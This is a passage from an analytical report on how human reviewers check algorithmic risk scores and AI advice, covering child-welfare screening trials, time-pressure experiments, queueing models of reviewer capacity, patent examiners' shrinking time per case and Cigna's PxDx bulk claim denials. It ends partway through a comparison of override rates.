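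The comparison on equity was easier because it required no guesses about hospital visits. Relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when staff used the score than they would have been under the algorithm alone, though some of these estimates were imprecise. Cheng and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for Allegheny in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Rittenhouse and colleagues regard that comparison as purely theoretical, since the tool was not designed to run without staff.

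Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, reached a less favourable conclusion about staff. In a large county in the western United States, a technical limit meant only teams meeting in the morning could see a score. The researchers compared the morning teams' decisions with those of afternoon teams, before and after the tool launched in December 2021, using about 130,000 observations of children in referrals.

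Morning teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation, but the effects were small and faded over time. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because morning and afternoon teams saw different kinds of cases and the researchers lacked exact records of which team had handled each case before the launch.

The score also predicted removal within two years better than the staff's real decisions, which did not predict it. The comparison may have favoured staff, because their decision to investigate can itself lead to a removal.

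This does not necessarily contradict the Colorado simulation. The model only predicted removal, while staff had to decide whether the current allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. A family with a long history and a trivial new report may have a high risk of removal and still not need a visit. An agency that judges staff only by how well they predict removal will count the decision not to visit as an error. But if it accepts every decision that staff justify by the wider purpose of their job, it will never find any errors. Hospital records are a better test because they measure harm to the child and come from neither the model nor the agency.

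Who carried out the research matters too. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues developed the tool tested in Grimon and Mills's trial, which belongs to a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Both also co-wrote the Allegheny study on race. The hospital data provide some protection against bias in the trial, because the tool's developers did not have access to them. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the unflattering comparison of staff decisions with the score, where a developer's bias might favour the algorithm.

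### When do people and an algorithm beat either alone?

Whether people improve on an algorithm seems to depend on what knowledge they have that it lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations cited by Grimon and Mills, suggests that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone when the people have more expertise in part of the task and know which part it is. They can then rely on their own judgement for that part and on the algorithm for the rest.

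Much of the evidence fits the idea that reviewers add something when they have information the algorithm lacks. Volunteers who read the same few facts as a bail algorithm did worse than it did, even when they could see its predictions. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had heard the caller's account and had learned in training that the score did not include it. In Allegheny, staff had an unplanned advantage because the fault had removed facts from the model that they could still see in the records.

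Expertise alone does not ensure that a reviewer adds something the algorithm lacks. Grimon and Mills cite an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) as one of the studies that found a pattern of poor overrides. They doubt that such results carry over to social policy, partly because the experiment used historical cases. The datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled in 2026 also suggest that expertise is not enough on average, though not for every task.

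The Douglas County result is harder to explain. Staff there had the same kind of private information as the teams in the other Colorado trial, and a similar tool, yet the score rarely affected what they did. One possible explanation is that the Douglas teams had already reached a view when they saw the score, so they had a view to defend, while the other teams saw it before their main discussion. Another is that the recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff knew little about it. No trial has tested either explanation. It is also unclear whether the Douglas teams were wrong to keep their decisions, because the recordings do not show what happened to the children.

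Grimon and Mills conclude from their trial that giving an algorithm more data is not always better when people make the final decision. Their tool used several hundred facts about a family's past and none about the current allegation, which kept its role clear and reminded staff that they still had to think about the call. But leaving useful facts out of a model makes sense only if staff use those facts better than the model would, and the trial did not test a model that included them.

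The question is becoming more practical because newer AI tools could analyse written descriptions of the alleged abuse. Eiermann and colleagues ask how staff would respond to such a tool. Staff could no longer dismiss its score on the grounds that it left out the written report, but they would also lose the main advantage that has made their review useful.

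## How does time pressure change a reviewer's decisions?

A reviewer needs time to use information that the algorithm lacks. A call screener who has ten minutes can read a family's records and consider whether the score makes sense, but if she has only one minute, she may have to choose between the score and her first impression.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research which found that hurried people use less of the available information and may stop adjusting sooner from the first number they see. These findings suggest that hurried reviewers will stay closer to the score, though that doesn't necessarily mean they review it badly. Several experiments found that hurried reviewers do stay closer, but others did not.

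### Two effects of hurry

Time pressure can make reviewers follow the algorithm more, whether it is right or wrong. It can also make them worse at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones (a loss of discrimination). People often confuse these two effects because both can lower the correct-override rate.

Suppose every recommendation raises some doubt in the reviewer's mind, usually more if it is wrong, and she overrides when her doubt passes a certain level. Hurry may raise that level. She then overrides less often, but her doubts are as well founded as before. Or hurry may stop her from reading the file properly, so that her doubts become a poorer guide. Signal detection has a measure of how good a guide they are:

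*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *c* is the correct-override rate, *f* is the false-override rate, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *d′* is 0, the reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. The measure assumes that her doubts about right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of the same width.

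The table applies the usual override arithmetic to an algorithm that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. The reviewers are invented.

| Reviewer | *c* | *f* | *d′* | Algorithm's errors let through | Right recommendations spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Follows more | 46% | 5% | 1.5 | 54 | 45 | 99 |
| Discriminates less well | 42% | 12% | 1.0 | 58 | 108 | 166 |
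| Both | 30% | 5% | 1.1 | 70 | 45 | 115 |

The reviewer who simply follows the algorithm more often is right in 90.1% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the unhurried reviewer, but she lets through 14 more of the algorithm's errors. Her accuracy is higher because the unhurried reviewer overrode the algorithm too readily. Even the reviewer in the bottom row, who has also become worse at judging the recommendations, makes fewer total errors than the unhurried one. An office that counted only total errors would conclude that the deadline had improved its review, although having no review would have left only 100 errors. If the errors that get through are serious ones, such as leaving a child in danger, the office may be worse off despite the higher accuracy.

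Whether people do better by following an algorithm more often depends on how good it is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes an experiment in which people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. The experiment varied how much time they had and how reliable the aid was. People depended more on the aid when they were short of time, which improved overall performance if the aid was highly reliable and harmed it if the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller, probably the same one. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and did at least as well as the aid alone.

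### Do hurried people follow advice more?

Reviewers are usually short of time because other cases are waiting. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025), in *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, recreated this with a queue of simulated customers who wanted to hear a joke. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, then chose which of eight other jokes the customer would like most. Some participants had no algorithm. The rest could click a button to see and select the choice of an algorithm, which used the same four ratings and a database of other people's tastes. Some of them were given a good algorithm and others an inferior one. Participants earned more if the customer liked the joke and if the customer's total wait, including time in the queue,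 was short.

Under heavy load, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Each round lasted five minutes, so someone who spent 12 seconds on each customer would serve 25 and earn nothing for the dozen or so still waiting.

*Algorithm Reliance* reports that people were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when the algorithm was better and when the load was heavier. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations and those with the inferior one made slightly worse recommendations.

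Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than people without one only when they had both the better algorithm and a heavy load. This was surprising because clicking a button takes less time than comparing eight jokes, and everyone would have gained by working faster.

Advice can slow people down because they must also decide whether to take it. A participant who works out her own answer and then compares it with the algorithm's may need longer than someone who has no advice. Snyder and her colleagues found that people were averse to using the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions. However, participants with the better algorithm and a heavy load deliberated less when they used it, and worked especially quickly in the later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice.

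Much of the time that the algorithm saved came from participants thinking less about whether to accept its advice, which is the thinking that a reviewer in an office is supposed to do. Thinking less probably did little harm in this experiment, because participants had no private information about the customer. A manager who wants a risk score to speed up decisions, and also wants staff to consider each score carefully, may well not get both.

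Experts seem to lean on advice more under pressure too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Most were pathologists with over 15 years of experience. They first worked alone, then, after a break of two weeks, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers measured reliance as

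|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

where *I* is the specialist's estimate without the AI, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the specialist's estimate with the AI. As in the earlier experiments, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. On average, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017).

Some of that rise may be noise. The formula counts any change from the first estimate, even a change away from the AI's. For example, if the AI's estimate is 50% and a specialist goes from 30% to 20%, her reliance is 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25. Two estimates made weeks apart would differ somewhat even without the AI, and they probably differ more when people have only 10 seconds. The researchers also fitted a regression that takes direction into account. It gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. That supports the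 main result, though less reliable first estimates could also shift some of the weight to the AI's.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives nearly identical figures for reliance, 0.49 and 0.55, but it probably analyses the same 560 assessments, so it should not count as a second experiment. The specialists relied on the AI more under time pressure, but their average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5.

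*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in programming. Forty freelance developers had either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. The researchers estimated which steps each developer would have needed without the tools. The tools saved 45% of these steps for the developers with one hour and 31% for those with four (*p* = 0.018). However, the study was designed to test a new measure of reliance. The researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance and treated the difference as evidence that the measure works, so it would be circular to also treat it as strong evidence about time pressure.

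The effect of time pressure on people's reliance on an aid is not settled. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people search X-rays of luggage, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability, and varied the time allowed for each image, with one limit set at 4.5 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as a case where people relied less on the aid when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Cutting the time for revision usually reduced reliance on the AI, while cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect.

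Under time pressure, reviewers may favour whichever answer is quickest to give. That is the algorithm's answer if it is already on the screen, unless the reviewer has already reached her own, because reconsidering it takes time. This is only a guess, but it would explain why Cao's participants kept their first answers, whereas the pathologists moved towards the AI's.

### Do they miss more of its errors?

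Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating it. One medicine was best, another might be acceptable, and the others were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, an acceptable one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, and gave a reason that participants could check against the rules. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. When the timer ran out, it only turned red and counted into negative numbers.

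| Version | Accuracy without timer | Accuracy with timer | Agreed with wrong or second-best advice, without timer | The same, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | | |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

The accuracy figures count an acceptable medicine as half right. By this standard, the AI alone scored 0.70.

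With the timer running, people who immediately saw the AI's advice spent 41 seconds on a puzzle instead of 76. Their accuracy fell by only 3 points, compared with 15 for people without advice. But they also accepted more of the AI's errors. The AI failed to recommend the best medicine in about 40 of every 100 puzzles, and these people followed about 16 of those 40 recommendations without the timer and 24 with it (*p* = 0.008).

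People may have accepted more advice of every kind, or they may have stopped checking the AI's reasons properly. Agreement with bad advice would rise either way, so we can't tell from that rise alone which effect was at work.

Reviewers also vary widely around these averages. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves according to how often they agreed with bad advice. The half that agreed less often was more accurate than both the AI and the people without advice, even under time pressure. The other half was not clearly more accurate than the AI under time pressure. People who accept less bad advice can be expected to score better, but the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the next ten. So an organisation that shortens the time for each case may lose most of the benefit of review from some employees and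 much less from others.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) came closer to separating the two effects. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered first, then saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time by design, and could change their own. In one part, workers earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 in the parts without a limit, so they rushed even though they had time to spare.

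Haduong and Smith recorded how often workers who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often workers who were right resisted its wrong one. Among the 101 workers who saw a written explanation with each piece of advice, both rates fell significantly under the time limit. Haduong and Smith say that the workers relied more heavily on the AI, and one worker did report that in the timed cases they "just went with it". But heavier reliance alone would have made workers switch to right answers more often, so the fall in both rates looks more like workers became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

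This is the most direct evidence that time pressure makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong, but it is not strong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations and could produce one for either answer, so the explanations may have confused hurried readers in a way that a plain risk score would not. The two rates did not fall significantly for workers who saw no explanation or only highlighted words. In a statistical model of all the groups, time pressure made people less likely to resist wrong advice but had no clear effect on whether they switched to right advice. People also get only about 55% right when spotting fake reviews, little better than chance, so the workers had little skill that time pressure could reduce.

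The same experiment suggests that extra time alone does not improve accuracy. In another part, workers lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Rosbach and colleagues also concluded that time pressure made errors more severe but no more frequent. They counted the cases in which a specialist's own estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, but her estimate with the AI's wrong advice was on the other side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

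The difference of 8.4 points could easily be chance, although it makes sense that someone who moves further towards a wrong number will end up further from the truth. Individual errors varied so much that, with 19 cases on each side, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The equal counts are not conclusive either, because a sample this small could have missed a real difference of four percentage points in how often such errors occur.

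Across all the images, the specialists' average error was smaller when they had the AI. It was 12.2 points rather than 15.3 with the countdown, and 11.7 rather than 13.6 with no countdown. So although specialists relied somewhat more on the AI under time pressure, and it sometimes led those who had been right into error, their estimates were still better on average with it.

### How much do these experiments say about risk scores?

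Only two of the experiments on time pressure concern statistical predictions about individuals. One is the study with the jokes, where little was at stake. The other, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), by Rastogi and colleagues, is closer to the work of a loan officer or call screener. Participants used a student's past performance, personal characteristics and some demographic facts to predict whether the student would pass a class. They also saw an AI's prediction, and the researchers varied the time allowed for each student. According to Swaroop and colleagues, people with more time were readier to depart from the AI's prediction and made more use of what they knew. Rosbach and colleagues add that those with relevant knowledge were better at doing so. But the experiment measured anchoring by agreement with the AI, and less agreement is an improvement only if agreement falls more for wrong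 predictions than for right ones.

Most of the other tasks were closer to diagnosis than to forecasting. Reviewers can catch errors by rechecking the cells in an image or the rules for an alien's medicine, so time pressure could plausibly let more errors through, but rechecking a defendant's file cannot reveal whether he will come to court. Volunteers who predicted rearrest showed little ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones, so a deadline could not reduce that ability much. For reviewers like them, the main effect of time pressure may be that they follow the score more, which could even make their decisions more accurate.

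Time pressure probably does more harm when the reviewer has an advantage over the algorithm. The Allegheny screeners who limited the damage from faulty scores could open the county's records, and the Colorado teams heard the whole account of a call. Using either source takes time. No experiment has varied how much time people have to use private information about a case alongside a risk score, so the size of this effect is unknown.

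*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) reports that reviewers' success in face matching also depends on which algorithm they are checking. Most of the participants were laypeople working for small sums, except for the pathologists and the freelance developers. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, lowered reliance by about 0.06, roughly as much as the countdown raised it. More experienced staff may therefore be less inclined to follow a score when they are busy, but that helps only if they are right to resist it.

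A countdown also poorly reproduces the time pressure of real work, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because pathologists in practice hurry to get through a pile of specimens. Snyder's queue is closer to this, but each round lasted only five minutes.

Reviewers' habits may matter more than any single deadline. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using the algorithm. Swaroop's experiment shows why this gap matters. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and they agreed with bad advice only slightly more often in the timed blocks (56% against 51%, *p* = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people who had worked against the timer kept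 much of their speed after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If employees do the same, those who learn to hurry during a busy month may keep hurrying when the queue is short.

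## What do heavy caseloads do to the quality of review?

In the laboratory, an experimenter decides how long people have for each case, but in an office that time depends on how many cases arrive and how many people there are to read them. Before introducing a score, an agency can therefore calculate whether its staff will have time to review cases properly.

### Is there enough time?

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

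*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of cases that need review in a given period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs for each, and *C* is the reviewer time available. If *V* × *L* is larger than *C*, then *C* / (*V* × *L*) is the share of the work that staff can do. Naito's subject is AI-written submissions, such as patent applications, and the paper calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. But the arithmetic applies just as well to risk scores.

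Suppose a tool flags 3,000 cases a week and a proper review takes 12 minutes, so the agency needs 600 hours of review a week. Five reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a week on this have only 150 hours between them. They can give every case 3 minutes, or they can review 750 cases fully and leave 2,250 unread. The agency would need 20 reviewers to review every case properly.

Which of the two is better depends on what a reviewer can do in 3 minutes. In the invented figures below, 300 of the tool's recommendations (10%) are wrong and 2,700 are right.

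| Way of working | Hours | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Full review of every case | 600 | 180 (60%) | 135 (5%) | 255 |
| Full review of a random quarter | 150 | 45 | 34 | 289 |
| 3 minutes each, looking for any reason to disagree | 150 | 90 (30%) | 135 (5%) | 345 |
| 3 minutes each, looking only for glaring mistakes | 150 | 60 (20%) | 27 (1%) | 267 |

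Hurried reviewers who second-guess the tool leave more errors than no review at all. Those who look only for obvious mistakes, such as another person's criminal record in the file, do almost as well as the reviewers with four times as many hours. Real rates could easily differ from these, and an agency that doesn't know its own rates can't tell which row applies to it.

Overload can also hide its own effects. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect. If the agency switches from reviewing every case to reviewing a random quarter, the number of wrong recommendations that staff catch falls from 180 to 45 a week. A manager who tracks that number might conclude that the tool had improved, even though the number staff didn't catch had risen from 120 to 255.

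The number of cases may also grow. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows only by a constant amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows by 30% a year and the staff is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff once would delay this by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument is about fields where anyone can submit as much as they like. A child protection agency can't control how many people call its hotline, but it can control how many calls its tool flags by setting the threshold.

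### What does a queue do to reviewers?

An agency can have enough time on average and still have long queues, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. For one reviewer and randomly timed arrivals, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as

*W* = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × *m*

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *m* is the average length of a review, and *v* is the variance of that length divided by *m*². If reviews average 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, *v* is 1. The average wait is then 48 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 108 minutes at 90%, and nearly four hours at 95%, so staff can be under severe pressure well before the workload reaches the limit.

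In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use this formula to work out how a sensible reviewer would respond to a queue. The reviewer checks drafts produced by an AI, such as computer code or a recommendation on a claim, and decides how long to spend on each. The work is purely theoretical, using numbers they chose themselves and no data from a real office.

The reviewer first glances at the draft and estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error. An error that gets through costs *K*. Each hour of checking costs *θ*, because everything else in the queue has to wait. After *r* hours of checking, the chance that an error remains has fallen to *πe*^(−*κr*), where *κ* measures how good the reviewer is at finding errors. The total expected cost is therefore

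*θr* + *Kπe*^(−*κr*)

At first, checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of *κKπ* per hour, and it costs *θ* per hour. It is worth starting only if *κKπ* is greater than *θ*, so the reviewer lets a draft through unread unless its risk is above

*π*\* = *θ* / (*κK*)

The reviewer checks riskier drafts until the remaining risk falls to *π*\*. When the queue is more congested, *θ* is higher, and so is *π*\*. More medium-risk drafts then go through unread, and the drafts that the reviewer does check are more likely to still contain an error.

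In one of the paper's examples, the number of drafts stays the same but more of them are risky, so they take longer to check and the queue grows. The threshold *π*\* rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. With the example's other numbers, a draft with a 30% chance of containing an error gets about 31 minutes of checking before the change and none after it. For a draft with a 40% chance, checking falls from 40 minutes to 6. The reviewer becomes less thorough as errors become more common. An increase in the number of drafts should also raise the threshold, but the example doesn't show by how much.

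In this model, reviewers can skip cases without being lazy or biased. Spatola similarly argued that accepting the output can be rational for employees with productivity targets. If staff skip cases for this reason, a reminder to be careful is unlikely to help, because it doesn't shorten the queue, make staff better at finding errors or make the consequences of a missed error more serious.

In the model, which concerns AI drafts, an error that gets through comes back to the same team as extra work, so the reviewer has a reason to look for it. When a reviewer accepts a mistaken recommendation to detain based on a risk score, the error creates no extra work, because nobody learns that the defendant would have come to court. A reviewer who worries only about errors that come back would therefore check even less than the model implies, and would check recommendations to release more carefully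 than recommendations to detain.

Another assumption of the model is that checking never does harm, but real reviewers often override correct recommendations. If they introduce more errors than they correct, letting more cases through unread would reduce errors. The rule also works well only if reviewers can tell at a glance which cases are risky. The volunteers who judged defendants showed little sign of knowing when the algorithm was wrong, and reviewers with no better judgement would skip cases more or less at random.

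Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a tool can save time on the average case and still make the queue longer. In their example, a job takes an hour by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft of it takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts come back later and need over two more hours on average. The average job now takes 51 minutes, yet if a new job arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because occasional long jobs delay all the jobs behind them. When the office is very busy, the saving in average time matters more, and the AI shortens the wait. In a benefits office, the jobs that come back would be complaints and appeals, and a manager who timed only the first review would miss them.

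### What happened when patent examiners had less time?

A study of examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office provides strong evidence from a real workplace about the effects of time per case. The examiners were not reviewing predictions, so the study is only indirect evidence about the review of risk scores.

A patent examiner reads an application, searches for earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Granting is therefore the default, much as an investigation is the default for high scores in Allegheny County.

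The office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application, and each promotion cuts that number by 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application, and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In one of the simplest fields, the hours fall from 19.7 to 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office had decided by 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so their results don't simply reflect differences between examiners who get promoted and those who don't. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners were unlikely to be getting better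 applications.

| Outcome | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.6% | +19.0 points |
| Share of the earlier work cited in a patent that the examiner had found | 54.5% | −4.0 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −4.4 points |
| Patents renewed at 4 years | 88.6% | −21.7 points |
| Patents renewed at 8 years | 71.6% | −41.7 points |

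Examiners with less time apparently searched less and granted more applications. Their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method, and by 10.8 points when the researchers separated the effect of promotion from that of years of service. The researchers estimate that the office's grant rate would be about 14 points lower if every examiner had as many hours as those at the GS-7 pay grade.

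Promotions change more than the hours, so the researchers considered other explanations. Experience is unlikely to be the cause, because examiners who stayed at the same grade eventually granted fewer patents, and their grant rate then jumped at the next promotion. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rate was about 7 points lower than when they reached that grade. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because pay rises within a grade did not have the same effect.

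Looser supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions allow examiners to sign off some or all of their own decisions. Grants also rose at earlier promotions, where the formal rules on supervision stayed the same, but Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally check promoted staff less. They argue that lack of time is the better explanation because rejections for obviousness fell the most consistently. These take the most work, since the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. Rejections on the grounds that an invention was useless or not the kind of thing the law protects, which need no such search, did not fall. Lack of time would be expected to produce this pattern, but a supervisor who stopped checking the hardest work could produce it too.

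It is much less clear whether the additional patents were invalid, because no one re-examined them for the study. It used renewals and later citations as signs of quality, but an owner may stop paying to renew a valid patent that has no commercial value. The extra patents also can't fully explain the falls in renewals. If a GS-14 examiner's grant rate is 19 points higher, the extra patents make up roughly a quarter of all those the examiner grants. Even if owners had renewed none of them, the renewal rate could hardly have fallen by 42 points. Citations also provide little evidence that the extra patents were invalid, since they rose over the first promotions and fell over the later ones, and the difference between GS-7 and GS-14 was not significant. The figures above come from the working paper. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) published a later version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

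The study is therefore good evidence that people with less time per case choose the default more often, and weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. It also suggests that staff with ten hours or more per case can still be short of time. If time pressure has the same effect on decisions made with risk scores, a heavy caseload should push staff towards whichever option takes the least work. In Allegheny, this would mean more investigations of high-scoring families, because closing the case requires a supervisor to override the software. In an office where staff must write a justification for refusing a loan the tool would approve, it would mean more loans.

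A score may also reduce the effect of having less time. The AI's advice did this in Swaroop's experiment, but the patent examiners had no similar aid.

### Do busy staff make worse overrides?

The field studies of risk scores described so far give no direct evidence on how heavy caseloads affect review, because none compares the same staff's correct-override and false-override rates in quiet and busy weeks.

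Staff who override predictions less often in busy weeks may have stopped making pointless changes or stopped noticing errors. To tell which, researchers would have to know or estimate the outcomes as well as the override rate.

A bail court might provide evidence of how caseload affects the quality of review. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges worked rotating shifts, and the number of people arrested presumably varied from one shift to the next. Researchers could estimate how well judges perform relative to the algorithm on busy shifts and on quiet ones. They would have to compare similar defendants, since a crowded Saturday night probably brings in different defendants from a quiet Tuesday morning.

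Until somebody does such a study, the reasons to expect heavy caseloads to make overrides worse come from laboratory experiments, theory and evidence from other kinds of work.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". These figures came from internal documents that ProPublica had obtained with another outlet, The Capitol Forum. The two outlets had also interviewed former employees.

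Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 60,000 hours at 12 minutes each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would be about 40 hours of work at the faster speed and about 12 years of full-time work at the slower one. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 denials at a time. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

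PxDx applied rules and did not make statistical predictions. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures that it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure didn't match its diagnosis, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a doctor to sign. It produced no risk score whose calibration could be checked. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though a computer that applies a fixed list is following one in the ordinary sense of the word. The case is therefore evidence about how people sign off automated recommendations in bulk, not about how well they can judge predictions.

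A doctor who read the patient's file might still have found a good reason for a test that was not on the list. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records in this process. If so, the doctors could hardly have recognised a wrong denial, and the review was only a formality.

This does not show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica describes one patient, himself a doctor, whose bone pain led to a $350 blood test. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the number of successful appeals would also be a poor guide, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

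Cigna had designed the process to avoid individual review, so it would also be misleading to blame the speed on an unexpectedly heavy caseload. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so for cheap tests it had been cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. At even $200 per claim, having doctors review those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings. Alan Muney, who helped create the process, said individual review would have required many more doctors.

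Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. It denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not keep anyone from receiving care. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. But in its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna admits that it has used PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

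Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) mentions the 1.2 seconds only as the plaintiffs' allegation. The court found no genuine dispute that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that patients get a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and there were no such letters for these three. They were thus apparently wrong to believe that an automated process had rejected their claims.

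The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. But he allowed some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) to continue, because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case by agreement in August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). The other two were still gathering evidence later that month, when they and Cigna asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

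## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

Cigna's monthly scorecards counted the cases each doctor handled, so a doctor who signed every denial without reading it would have scored very well. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, looks like a better measure, and regulators also take an interest in it. A rate close to zero makes people suspect that nobody is checking, while a higher one tends to reassure them.

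### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff in each office override 50.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
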